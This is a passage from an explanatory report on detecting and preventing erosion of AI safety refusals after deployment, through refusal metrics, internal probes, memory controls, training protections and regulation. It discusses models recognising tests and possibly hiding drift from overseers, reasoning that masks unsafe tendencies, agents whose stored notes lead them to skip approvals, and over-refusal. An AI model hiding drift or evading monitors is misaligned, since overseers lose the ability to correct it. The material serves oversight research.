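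The false-alarm rate may also be wrong in practice. In *Online Shift Detection*, the chart raised false alarms nearly all the time in one run of an experiment with more irregular data, but had a false-alarm rate of 6.6% in another run of nominally the same experiment. The paper doesn't explain the difference, so an overseer should test the chart on repeated tests of the unchanged release version before relying on it.

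### A lower threshold or poorer recognition

A model can refuse fewer harmful requests because it says yes more readily or because it has become worse at recognising harm. Refusals of harmful requests can't distinguish the two, but adding refusals of harmless requests can. Signal detection theory, which *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies to a model's decisions about when to act, assumes that each request gives the model some amount of evidence and that the model responds when the evidence passes a threshold. Let H be the share of harmful requests refused and F the share of harmless requests refused. Then

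d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)],

where z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve. A higher d′ means that the model's refusals separate harmful from harmless requests better. A higher c means that it needs stronger signs of harm before it refuses, or in other words has a lower threshold for saying yes. In this invented example, both later versions refuse 90% of harmful requests:

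| Version | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 98% | 10% | 3.34 | −0.39 |
| Says yes more readily | 90% | 2% | 3.34 | 0.39 |
| Recognises harm less well | 90% | 31% | 1.78 | −0.39 |

The Llama-3 model that refused fewer harmful and harmless requests after training on code, summaries and science questions seems mainly to have developed a higher threshold for refusing. Its refusal rates give a d′ of about 1.0 before training and 1.6 after, so its refusals separated harmful from harmless requests better, even though it complied with more of the harmful ones.

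Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, found a similar pattern when they gave 13 models different standing instructions. After accounting for other factors, the type of instruction explained 29% of the remaining variation in the threshold, c, but only 8% in discriminability, d′. All 13 refused more readily when the instructions stressed refusing than when they stressed answering. Stored notes also add text to the prompt, so memory-based drift may mostly move the threshold. However, the study didn't test memories, and it tested its three frontier models on only about 30 requests each.

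The model must refuse enough of the harmless requests at the start for a drop in refusals to be measurable. Jordan found that current models refused at most 2.8% of the requests in XSTest, an older test of over-refusal, compared with 15.2% to 45.2% in the newer FalseReject. Refusals on XSTest can hardly fall further, so it would be a poor measure of a falling threshold.

### Judges, reasoning and test recognition

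Refusal rates also depend on which answers are counted as refusals, and searching for stock phrases is an unreliable way to count them. Jordan found that this method put GPT-5 mini's refusal rate at 32.8%, compared with 20.9% according to AI judges, because the model often opened with a refusal and then answered. For Claude Opus 5, the method gave 7.0%, compared with the judges' 11.5%. Many of Opus 5's apparent refusals also came from an outside filter. On one set of harmless requests, the filter blocked 17.4% and the model refused another 6.2%. An overseer should record filter blocks and model refusals separately, because an unchanged filter could hide a decline in the model's own refusals.

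The judge should be a frozen model, so that it applies the same standard to every version. Its biases only partly cancel when it rates two versions, although Kaplan argues that they cancel and that a fixed judge therefore needn't be more capable than the system it judges. A judge that consistently misses some harmful answers will also understate an increase in them. Kaplan's judge of medical advice labelled 77% of known harmful answers as harmful, so when it labelled 54% of a model's answers harmful, the true share was probably closer to 70%. If the judge has to be replaced, the new one should also score the saved answers from earlier checkpoints.

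Reasoning before an answer can hide drift. Kaplan trained copies of Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, varying the share that was subtly harmful, and then asked whether they would take resources or powers that their tasks didn't require. The copy trained on 75% harmful advice gave the safe answer 1.2 percentage points less often than a copy trained only on good advice, which is within the noise. With its reasoning switched off, it gave the safe answer 30.4 points less often. About 256 tokens of reasoning were enough to hide most of the difference. Overseers should therefore test models with reasoning on and off, especially if the operator may later shorten the reasoning to save money. The result comes from one small model, and nobody knows whether reasoning hides as much drift in larger ones.

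Singapore AISI lists models' ability to recognise tests among the problems that now seriously hamper safety testing. Kaplan mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a Claude model because the model appeared to know it was being tested. But recognising a test doesn't always change behaviour. In Kaplan's experiments, drift was no smaller on questions that looked more like tests, and he cites research in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as they did otherwise.

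The main danger in measuring drift is that the share of probes an agent recognises changes between checkpoints. If it recognises 10% of them at release and 60% a year later, its refusal rate on the probe set could hold steady while its everyday behaviour gets worse. The overseer should look for signs of recognition at every checkpoint, although an agent that hides its drift on purpose might not show any.

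### Measuring refusal inside the model

Reading the model's internal activity could reveal changes that don't show in its answers. In January 2026, the Oxford group identified a research gap in checking whether refusal mechanisms survive an update. By November, *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable* had reported a simple version of this check. The researchers trained small classifiers on the original models' internal activity to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, then applied the classifiers unchanged to 138 versions fine-tuned on harmless data.

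Of these versions, 84 had become at least ten points more likely to fulfil harmful requests. At the last word of a request, the classifiers still separated harmful from harmless requests about as well as in the original models. Just before the answer begins, the separation in those 84 had shrunk to a median of 38% of its original size. So the models still represented the requests as harmful, but this affected their answers less, which fits a lower threshold for complying. Among versions of the same original model, a smaller separation just before the answer went with a larger loss of refusals, so an overseer could use a shrinking separation as a quick warning.

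Internal readings can't replace the refusal rate. The same amount of shrinkage meant different losses in different models, and the classifiers were less accurate on requests from new sources. The classifiers also show only what information is present, which the model may not use. Kaplan found that training on correct medical advice shifted Qwen's "power-seeking" reading about twice as much as the further shift from harmful advice, even though the correct advice had not made the model's behaviour less safe. An unusual reading is therefore weak evidence of harm by itself, but it is a reason to run more behavioural tests.

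### Simulating long deployments

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose trajectory-centred evaluation, which examines what a system could become as well as what it has already become at a given checkpoint. Before release, evaluators would run many copies of the system through long simulated deployments. They would write some of the interactions, simulated users would react to the system in others, and some copies would choose their own tasks. At intervals, the evaluators would pause learning and measure each copy's abilities and tendencies.

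The results would show which kinds of behaviour the system can develop and how often. They would also provide training data for a forecasting monitor, which would predict a system's later behaviour from its current state and upcoming interactions. If it worked, it could warn an overseer before refusals weakened. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a statistical model that does something similar within one conversation, but they report no working forecaster for systems with stored memories or changing weights.

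Forecasts of a system's behavior may fail if tiny differences grow, because two copies with almost identical histories could end up behaving very differently. Small errors in measuring today's weather ruin long-range forecasts in the same way. If a difference doubles every week, measuring the starting state 100 times more precisely extends a useful forecast by less than seven weeks, since seven doublings multiply an error by 128. The simulated refund agent that changed after one high rating might be an example of this sensitivity, but one run isn't enough to tell.

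A system may also have several stable end states, which Pacchiardi and colleagues call attractors. One copy might settle into checking every refund and another into approving them all, with each copy's stored successes reinforcing its habit. Simulations that all start near the safe state would never reveal the other. Even if 300 representative simulations all end well, up to 1% of real deployments could still end badly (with 95% confidence). No number of good runs can rule out a bad end state, and an attacker can search for one.

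Pacchiardi and colleagues answer five objections. One is that no general-purpose learning system can avoid these obstacles. They reply that only experiments can settle this, which is a reason to start with today's systems. Another is that developers already can't test every agent that users build from a model. Pacchiardi and colleagues agree, and consider simulated deployments part of the solution.

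They also argue that existing output filters are not enough, because a system may develop harmful behaviour that the filters miss or catch too late. This seems right for new kinds of harm, although a fixed filter could still block familiar ones. They answer the objection that the proposal is nothing new, since evaluators already fine-tune and attack models before release, by arguing that current tests don't cover what each system experiences after deployment.

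The last objection is that researchers in online learning, where systems learn from a stream of data, already test after every step. Pacchiardi and colleagues consider this impossible for general-purpose systems that learn separately for each user. Such testing is more practical when a company updates one central model, as Cursor does. Simulations and forecasts are therefore most useful when a product has too many copies to test.

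### Many copies that learn separately

If each customer's agent has its own memory, an average refusal rate can hide a few very unsafe copies. Suppose 1% of copies have lost all their refusals and the rest still refuse 98% of harmful requests. The average is then about 97%, a one-point drop that even a test with 1,140 prompts would usually fail to detect.

Testing many copies with a few prompts each works better than testing a few copies with many prompts. If 1% of copies are damaged, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of including at least one of them, and a sample of five has a 5% chance. Twenty prompts per copy are enough to expose one that refuses nothing. Even a copy that refuses 80% of prompts would fulfil at least three of the 20 about four times in five. About two healthy copies in 300 would also fulfil three or more by chance, so the overseer should retest every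 suspicious copy with a larger set. The sample should include extra copies with long histories or unusual work, since they have had the most opportunity to change.

As in the four-arm test, each copy that learned separately counts as one observation. Copies that share a memory or receive the same updates count as less than one observation each, because one bad note can affect them all.

Copying an agent's memory for testing also means copying what its user told it, and some customers won't allow that. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest supplementing tests with a reporting system like the one regulators use to find side effects of drugs already on sale. Users could report an agent that skipped an approval or helped with something it should have refused. Such reports would miss harms that please the user, such as working malware written for an attacker, so other people affected by an agent's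 actions also need a way to report harm.

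## Keeping commitments in place and responding to drift

An overseer who finds drift can restore an earlier version of the system or try to repair the current one. Both have significant drawbacks, so developers also look for ways to train a model on new material without weakening its refusals.

### Mixing in safety examples

The simplest protection is to add examples of correct refusals to the new training data. Alssum and colleagues tested a stronger version called dark experience replay (DER). It stores harmful requests together with the scores that the safety-trained model gave to each possible next token. Fine-tuning then minimises

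task loss + λ × average of ‖f(x) − z‖²,

where f(x) is the current model's scores for a stored request x, z is the stored scores, and λ sets how much the difference counts. A model that still refuses but has become less sure of it also pays this penalty, so DER can resist erosion before any refusal disappears.

The stored requests made up only 5% of the new training data. After training on maths problems, the model fulfilled 0.5% of harmful requests with DER and 66.0% without it, while its maths accuracy was 22.0% with DER and 24.8% without it. When a tenth of the maths data was harmful, DER reduced the share of harmful requests the model fulfilled from 76.7% to 2.3%. But that model also refused 14.4% of harmless requests that look dangerous, compared with 1.3% without protection. This may be because DER's store contained only harmful requests and refusals.

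Another method in the same study, learning without forgetting, needs no safety examples. It keeps the model's internal activity on the new task close to that of the safety-trained model. When a tenth of the training data was harmful, the model fulfilled 2.7% of harmful requests and refused only 3.0% of harmless ones. When a fifth was harmful, it fulfilled 55.6% of harmful requests. The published compliance rates for this method are identical for clean and partly harmful data on all three tasks. That may be a copying error, so the good result needs confirming.

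### Filtering the training examples

Bach and colleagues removed the training examples most likely to do damage. Their method discards examples with an unusually high or low loss, calculates the gradient of each remaining example, and trains on the 20% of the batch whose gradients are closest to the median size. Average compliance with harmful requests across four harmless tasks fell from 36.7% to 10.2% in Qwen2.5 and from 44.2% to 18.3% in Llama 3.1. Calculating the extra gradients increased computation by 51%.

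Some of this benefit came from training on less data. Selecting examples at random cut Llama's harmful compliance to 31.9%, nearly half of the improvement, and Qwen's to 31.1%, about a fifth. Choosing the examples with the smallest gradients lowered harmful compliance further, to 13.3% for Llama and 8.4% for Qwen, but reduced task performance by 0.8 to 1.9 points.

The filter may work less well against slow drift. At release, CodeBot would almost certainly refuse to give malware to a user who objects, so an example in which it complies would have a large gradient, and the filter would probably drop it. But the method calculates gradients with the current model. If CodeBot became a little more willing each week, the same example would eventually have an ordinary gradient and pass the filter.

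### Projecting updates away from safety

Projection changes the update instead of the data. In the earlier two-weight example, the task gradient was (3, 1) and the safety gradient was (−2, 1), so learning the task raised the safety loss. One method in the study by Alssum and colleagues, A-GEM, removes the conflicting part:

(3, 1) − (−5/5) × (−2, 1) = (1, 2).

Here −5 is the dot product of the two gradients and 5 is the squared length of the safety gradient. The new update no longer raises the safety loss, at least for a small step. But it lowers the task loss by 0.05 instead of 0.1, so the model learns the task half as fast.

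A-GEM cut harmful compliance after maths training to 0.9%, but the figure was 16.6% when a tenth of the data was harmful. Projection methods like A-GEM preserve refusals best when the new task conflicts with them only by accident, as maths does. If the new data teaches the model to comply with harmful requests, learning the task and preserving refusals require opposite changes to the model.

### How SafeAnchor works

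SafeAnchor, the method that Guo and colleagues tested on a sequence of medical, legal and programming data, combines projection with a penalty, a regular test and corrective training. To find the directions to protect, it calculates gradients for 500 examples of correct refusals and helpful answers. On average, about eight directions per layer account for 90% of the variation in these gradients, although the adapter for a single layer can contain 131,072 numbers. SafeAnchor then replaces the task gradient g with

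g′ = g − VVᵀg,

where the columns of V are the protected directions. VVᵀg is the part of the update that lies along them.

Removing all of this part slowed learning, so SafeAnchor puts some of it back:

ĝ = g′ + α × VVᵀg.

The number α lies between 0 and 1 and is smallest in the layers that matter most for safety. This raised the average task score from 58.3 to 60.8 and, surprisingly, the safety score from 79.6 to 82.4. Full projection may also have blocked changes that would have strengthened refusals.

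The penalty discourages the model from changing its answers to the 500 safety examples. After the t-th subject it equals

γ × average of D(pₜ₋₁ ‖ pₜ),

where pₜ₋₁ and pₜ are the probabilities that the previous and current models give to possible answers, and γ is a weight. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two models agree. It grows when the current model gives a low probability to something its predecessor would probably have written.

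After each subject, SafeAnchor also sends the model 200 harmful requests. If the refusal rate is below 95% of its original value, SafeAnchor gives the model 200 steps of corrective training on a mixture of safety examples and current task data, and up to 200 more if the rate is still below that threshold.

| Protection | Safety score after three subjects | Safety score after five | Task score after three |
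|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.6 | 24.9 | 62.7 |
| Mixing in 10% safety data | 64.8 | 50.9 | 60.9 |
| SafeGrad (projection alone) | 67.4 | 54.3 | 59.2 |
| SafeAnchor | 85.2 | 81.6 | 61.4 |

SafeAnchor kept most of the original model's safety score of 91.4 and took about 1.3 times as long as ordinary training. The score doesn't account for refusals of harmless requests, so some of the preserved caution could be over-refusal.

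The final score is also hard to reconcile with the alarm threshold. Guo and colleagues set the threshold at 0.95 × 91.4, or 86.8, and report that every repair brought the model back above it. Each run should therefore have ended above 86.8, but the average final score was 85.2. This discrepancy may be part of the earlier confusion over whether 91.4 is a refusal rate or a combined score.

Mixing in safety data worked much less well for Guo and colleagues than for Alssum and colleagues, whose similar method held harmful compliance to between 5.8% and 7.2% even with harmful training data. Adapting the model three times instead of once may explain part of the difference, and so may the safety data. Guo and colleagues took theirs from BeaverTails, which also contains harmful answers that Alssum and colleagues used to damage their models. If harmful answers got into the mixture, they would have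 undone some of its benefit.

### A penalty that moves with the model

SafeAnchor's penalty compares each model with its predecessor, while its alarm compares each model with the original. The penalty can therefore allow safety losses to build up over many updates, though the alarm would catch them.

For example, suppose a model refuses a certain request with a probability of 98%, and this falls to 80%. If it happens in one update, the divergence is

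0.98 × ln(0.98/0.80) + 0.02 × ln(0.02/0.20) ≈ 0.153.

If the probability instead falls by two points in each of nine updates, the nine divergences add up to only about 0.024, so the model loses the same 18 points for less than a sixth of the penalty. After the first few updates, the penalty even discourages a return to 98%, because the previous version no longer refused that often.

The alarm limits the total loss, but it may go off often. Guo and colleagues found that SafeAnchor lost about two points per subject and that repairs raised its score to 88.9 on average. At that rate, the score would fall below 86.8 again after two more updates. A product that updates every five hours would need a repair about twice a day.

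DER avoids this problem because its stored scores always come from the original safety-trained model. SafeAnchor could do the same by saving the release version's answers to the 500 safety examples once and using them in every later penalty. If the developer deliberately changed a commitment, they would need to replace the affected answers, or the penalty would work against the change.

Training a model to stay close to a fixed reference doesn't guarantee that it will keep its safety commitments. When Bach and colleagues penalised divergence from the original aligned model, harmful compliance in Qwen2.5 fell only from 36.7% to 33.5%. The strength of the penalty and the prompts on which the developer measures divergence probably both matter.

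### Certified limits on change

None of these methods guarantees that a model will stay safe. In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) calculate a range for each weight so that the model meets a chosen requirement as long as every weight is within its range. If an update would take a weight outside its range, the method moves it back to the nearest permitted value. For instance, if a weight has a range of 0.45 to 0.58 and an update would move it to 0.63, the method sets it to 0.58.

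This prevents small updates from adding up to erosion below the certified level, because a thousand of them must stay within the same ranges as one large update. The guarantee also holds for any data or training method.

It does depend on how well the test examples represent real use. To allow for chance with 95% confidence, the worst error rate on n examples must be below the permitted rate by at least

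√(ln 20 / 2n).

With 1,140 harmful requests in the test, this margin is about 3.6 percentage points. To certify that a model fulfils at most 5% of harmful requests, a developer would have to show that it fulfils at most 1.4% of the test requests under every permitted combination of weights. The guarantee would not cover new kinds of requests.

So far, the method has certified accuracy on tasks such as classifying images and hate speech, but it has not certified refusals. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues used small networks or changed only the final layer of a larger one. In deep networks, their worst-case estimates become so conservative that the early layers can hardly change. A certified chatbot that learns freely from its users is therefore still a long way off.

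### Protecting an agent's memory

For agents that learn through stored notes, Shao and colleagues tried the much simpler protection of instructing the agent to treat memories only as references. The table shows SE-Agent's refusals and the share of 50 ordinary software problems it solved.

| SE-Agent | Malicious requests refused | Ordinary problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Without memory | 99.4% | 46.0% |
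| With memory | 54.4% | 60.0% |
| With memory and the instruction | 66.9% | 60.0% |

The instruction did not hurt the agent's performance on ordinary work, but it restored only 12.5 of the 45 points the agent had lost. A similar warning reduced unsafe responses in the handwritten sales, service, medical and financial cases from 71.8% to 51.4%. Deleting the whole memory would presumably restore the refusals, but it would also remove what helped the agent solve seven more of the 50 problems.

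Agents may also store tools they find online. When Shao and colleagues told agents to check a project's safety before turning it into a tool, Qwen3-235B rejected 69.0% of projects containing hidden malicious code, up from 7.3%. Every project in this test was malicious, so the result doesn't show how many useful tools the agent would also have rejected.

Better control over what goes into memory could prevent some of these problems. When an agent is allowed to skip an approval, it should record who gave permission, for which task and until when. The refund agent's note might become "Manager allowed refunds under $20 without approval during the system failure on 3 March; expires 4 March". After that date, the software would stop showing the agent the note, and the agent would have to ask again.

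Expiry dates limit how many mistaken permissions can build up. If an agent writes one overly broad permission a week and each lasts four weeks, about four are active at any time. Without expiry dates, there would be 52 after a year. This is an untested design suggestion. Only a person should be able to renew a permission, because an agent that renews its own could keep it forever. Prohibitions shouldn't expire automatically, or the agent would lose its refusals too.

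A reviewer should also compare each new lesson with the conversation it came from before the agent can use it. A rule that the agent drew too broadly from one chore, as in *The Memory Trap*, can look like a reasonable preference to someone who reads only the lesson. If the agent produces too many lessons for people to read, a frozen model could read them all and send reviewers those that grant permission or remove a check.

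When a reviewer finds a bad lesson in an agent's notes, deleting the original note may not be enough, because the agent may have already copied the lesson into a summary, built a tool from it or passed it to another agent. Each stored item should therefore link to the items it came from, so that an operator can find and delete everything derived from a bad note.

### Why text is easier to undo

Stored text has two advantages over changed weights. People can read it, and software can remove one item without changing the others. An overseer who suspects a note can run the agent on the same task with and without it to see whether the agent's behaviour changes.

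A weight update mixes the effects of many examples across millions of weights, and later updates build on the result. If update 12 weakened a refusal, subtracting its changes from the model after update 40 might not restore the refusal, because the 28 later updates started from the altered weights. Storing updates as separate adapters makes them easier to remove, but an adapter trained on top of a bad one may depend on it.

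Readable text can still cause harm that a reader wouldn't expect. SE-Agent's memories came from solving ordinary software problems, and a reviewer looking for dangerous instructions might well have approved them all. Overseers therefore need to test the agent's behaviour as well as read its memories.

### What to do after an alarm

An alarm could be due to chance, a deliberate improvement or safety drift. An overseer can work through these possibilities in six steps:

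1. Confirm the drop on fresh probes. Give the same new requests, both harmful and harmless, to the current version and the release version.
2. Stop learning, and save the current weights, memory and logs. If the possible harm is serious, do this before confirming the drop, and move users to an earlier version or restrict what the system can do.
3. Locate the responsible updates by testing saved checkpoints. If the refusal rate dropped suddenly, repeatedly testing the middle of the remaining range will find one bad update among 40 in at most six tests. A steady decline has no single culprit, so look for something the updates had in common.
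4. Decide whether the change is justified, by comparing it with the record of what the developer meant to change.
5. Roll back to an earlier version, or repair the current one.
6. Retest against the release baseline, using probes that played no part in the repair.

Suppose CodeBot updates its weights every night, and the overseer gets an alarm after update 40. The table shows invented refusal rates for the versions the overseer then compares.

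| Version of CodeBot | Harmful requests, usual probes | Harmful requests, fresh probes | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 98% | 98% | 10% |
| After update 20 | 98% | 98% | 5% |
| After update 40 | 91% | 91% | 4% |
| After update 40, with quick repair | 99% | 93% | 24% |
| Rebuilt from update 20 | 98% | 97.5% | 5% |

The seven-point drop, measured on 1,140 fresh harmful requests, has a standard error of about 0.9 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The overseer stops the nightly updates and moves users back to the version from update 20, the last one tested before the decline.

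The refusal rate fell steadily after update 20, so no single night's update caused the drop. The overseer finds in the logs that the developer began rewarding CodeBot on the night of update 20 for satisfying users who objected to a refusal. The developer meant to reduce over-refusal, and the drop from 10% to 5% in refusals of harmless requests was justified. But nobody decided that CodeBot should write malware for anyone who objects, so the drop in refusals of harmful requests is drift.

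The team first tries a quick repair by training the current version on stored refusals. CodeBot then refuses 99% of the usual harmful probes but only 93% of the fresh ones, because it has learned to recognise familiar prompts. The repair has also made it refuse too much, and it now turns down nearly a quarter of harmless requests.

The team then returns to update 20 and repeats the next 20 updates without the conversations in which users objected. This takes longer, but it also tests the diagnosis, because refusals would have fallen again if something else had caused the drift. The rebuilt version refuses 97.5% of fresh harmful requests. Allowing for chance, it could be at most about 1.5 points below the release version, within the two-point limit used earlier. Learning can resume without the faulty reward, and the release version remains the reference.

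### How repairs fail in practice

Published repairs have had mixed results. Shao and colleagues trained a self-taught Absolute-Zero model on 1,000 pairs of safer and less safe answers. Its share of safe responses rose from 59.5% to 62.75%. Out of 400 responses, the model regained about 13 of the 18 safe ones it had lost.

SafeAnchor's repairs raised the measured score by 2.7 points on average, but there were only three of them. Guo and colleagues checked each repair on the same 200 requests that had set off the alarm, so 2.7 points is about five requests. Models that score just below a threshold often do so partly by chance, so some would probably have scored higher on a second test without the repair. Increasing training from 200 steps to 800 raised the score by only 0.3 points and lowered task performance by a further 1.1.

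A repair can also make a model less useful. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reverse SafeAnchor's projection to reduce this loss of usefulness. They estimate which directions matter for general abilities and remove those from the safety update. Across their tests of safety and general ability, the average improvement from safety training rose from 34.0% to 42.7% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 19.7% to 33.0% in Llama 3.1-8B.

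The training that stopped guards from copying an earlier decision depended on including requests they should grant, and the same probably applies to restoring refusals. Repair data should therefore include harmless requests that closely resemble harmful ones. It should also explain why the harmful requests are harmful, since stock refusals tend not to last.

### Rules for systems that change after release

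The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes requiring a new evaluation once a system has drifted a set distance from its evaluated state. Developers would also have to log what the system learns, and regulators would monitor the system continually instead of approving it once. The group acknowledges that none of these ideas is fully developed. A drift limit, for example, needs a measure of distance. Behaviour on a fixed probe set would be a better measure than the size of the internal change, since Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found that two models could change by similar amounts while only one became less safe.

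The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has rules for high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. Article 43(4) exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment. Safety drift wouldn't qualify, because nobody planned it, but it would count as a substantial modification only if it affected compliance or changed the system's intended purpose. Article 15 also requires developers to limit the risk that biased outputs feed back into later learning, and Article 72 requires providers to monitor systems in use. These duties apply to uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, so they would not usually cover a coding assistant like CodeBot. Most of them were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the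 European Commission proposed a delay, so providers need to check the current date for their product. US guidance on medical devices takes a similar approach to planned changes. According to Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues, it allows manufacturers to plan updates if they can show beforehand that the updates will be safe.
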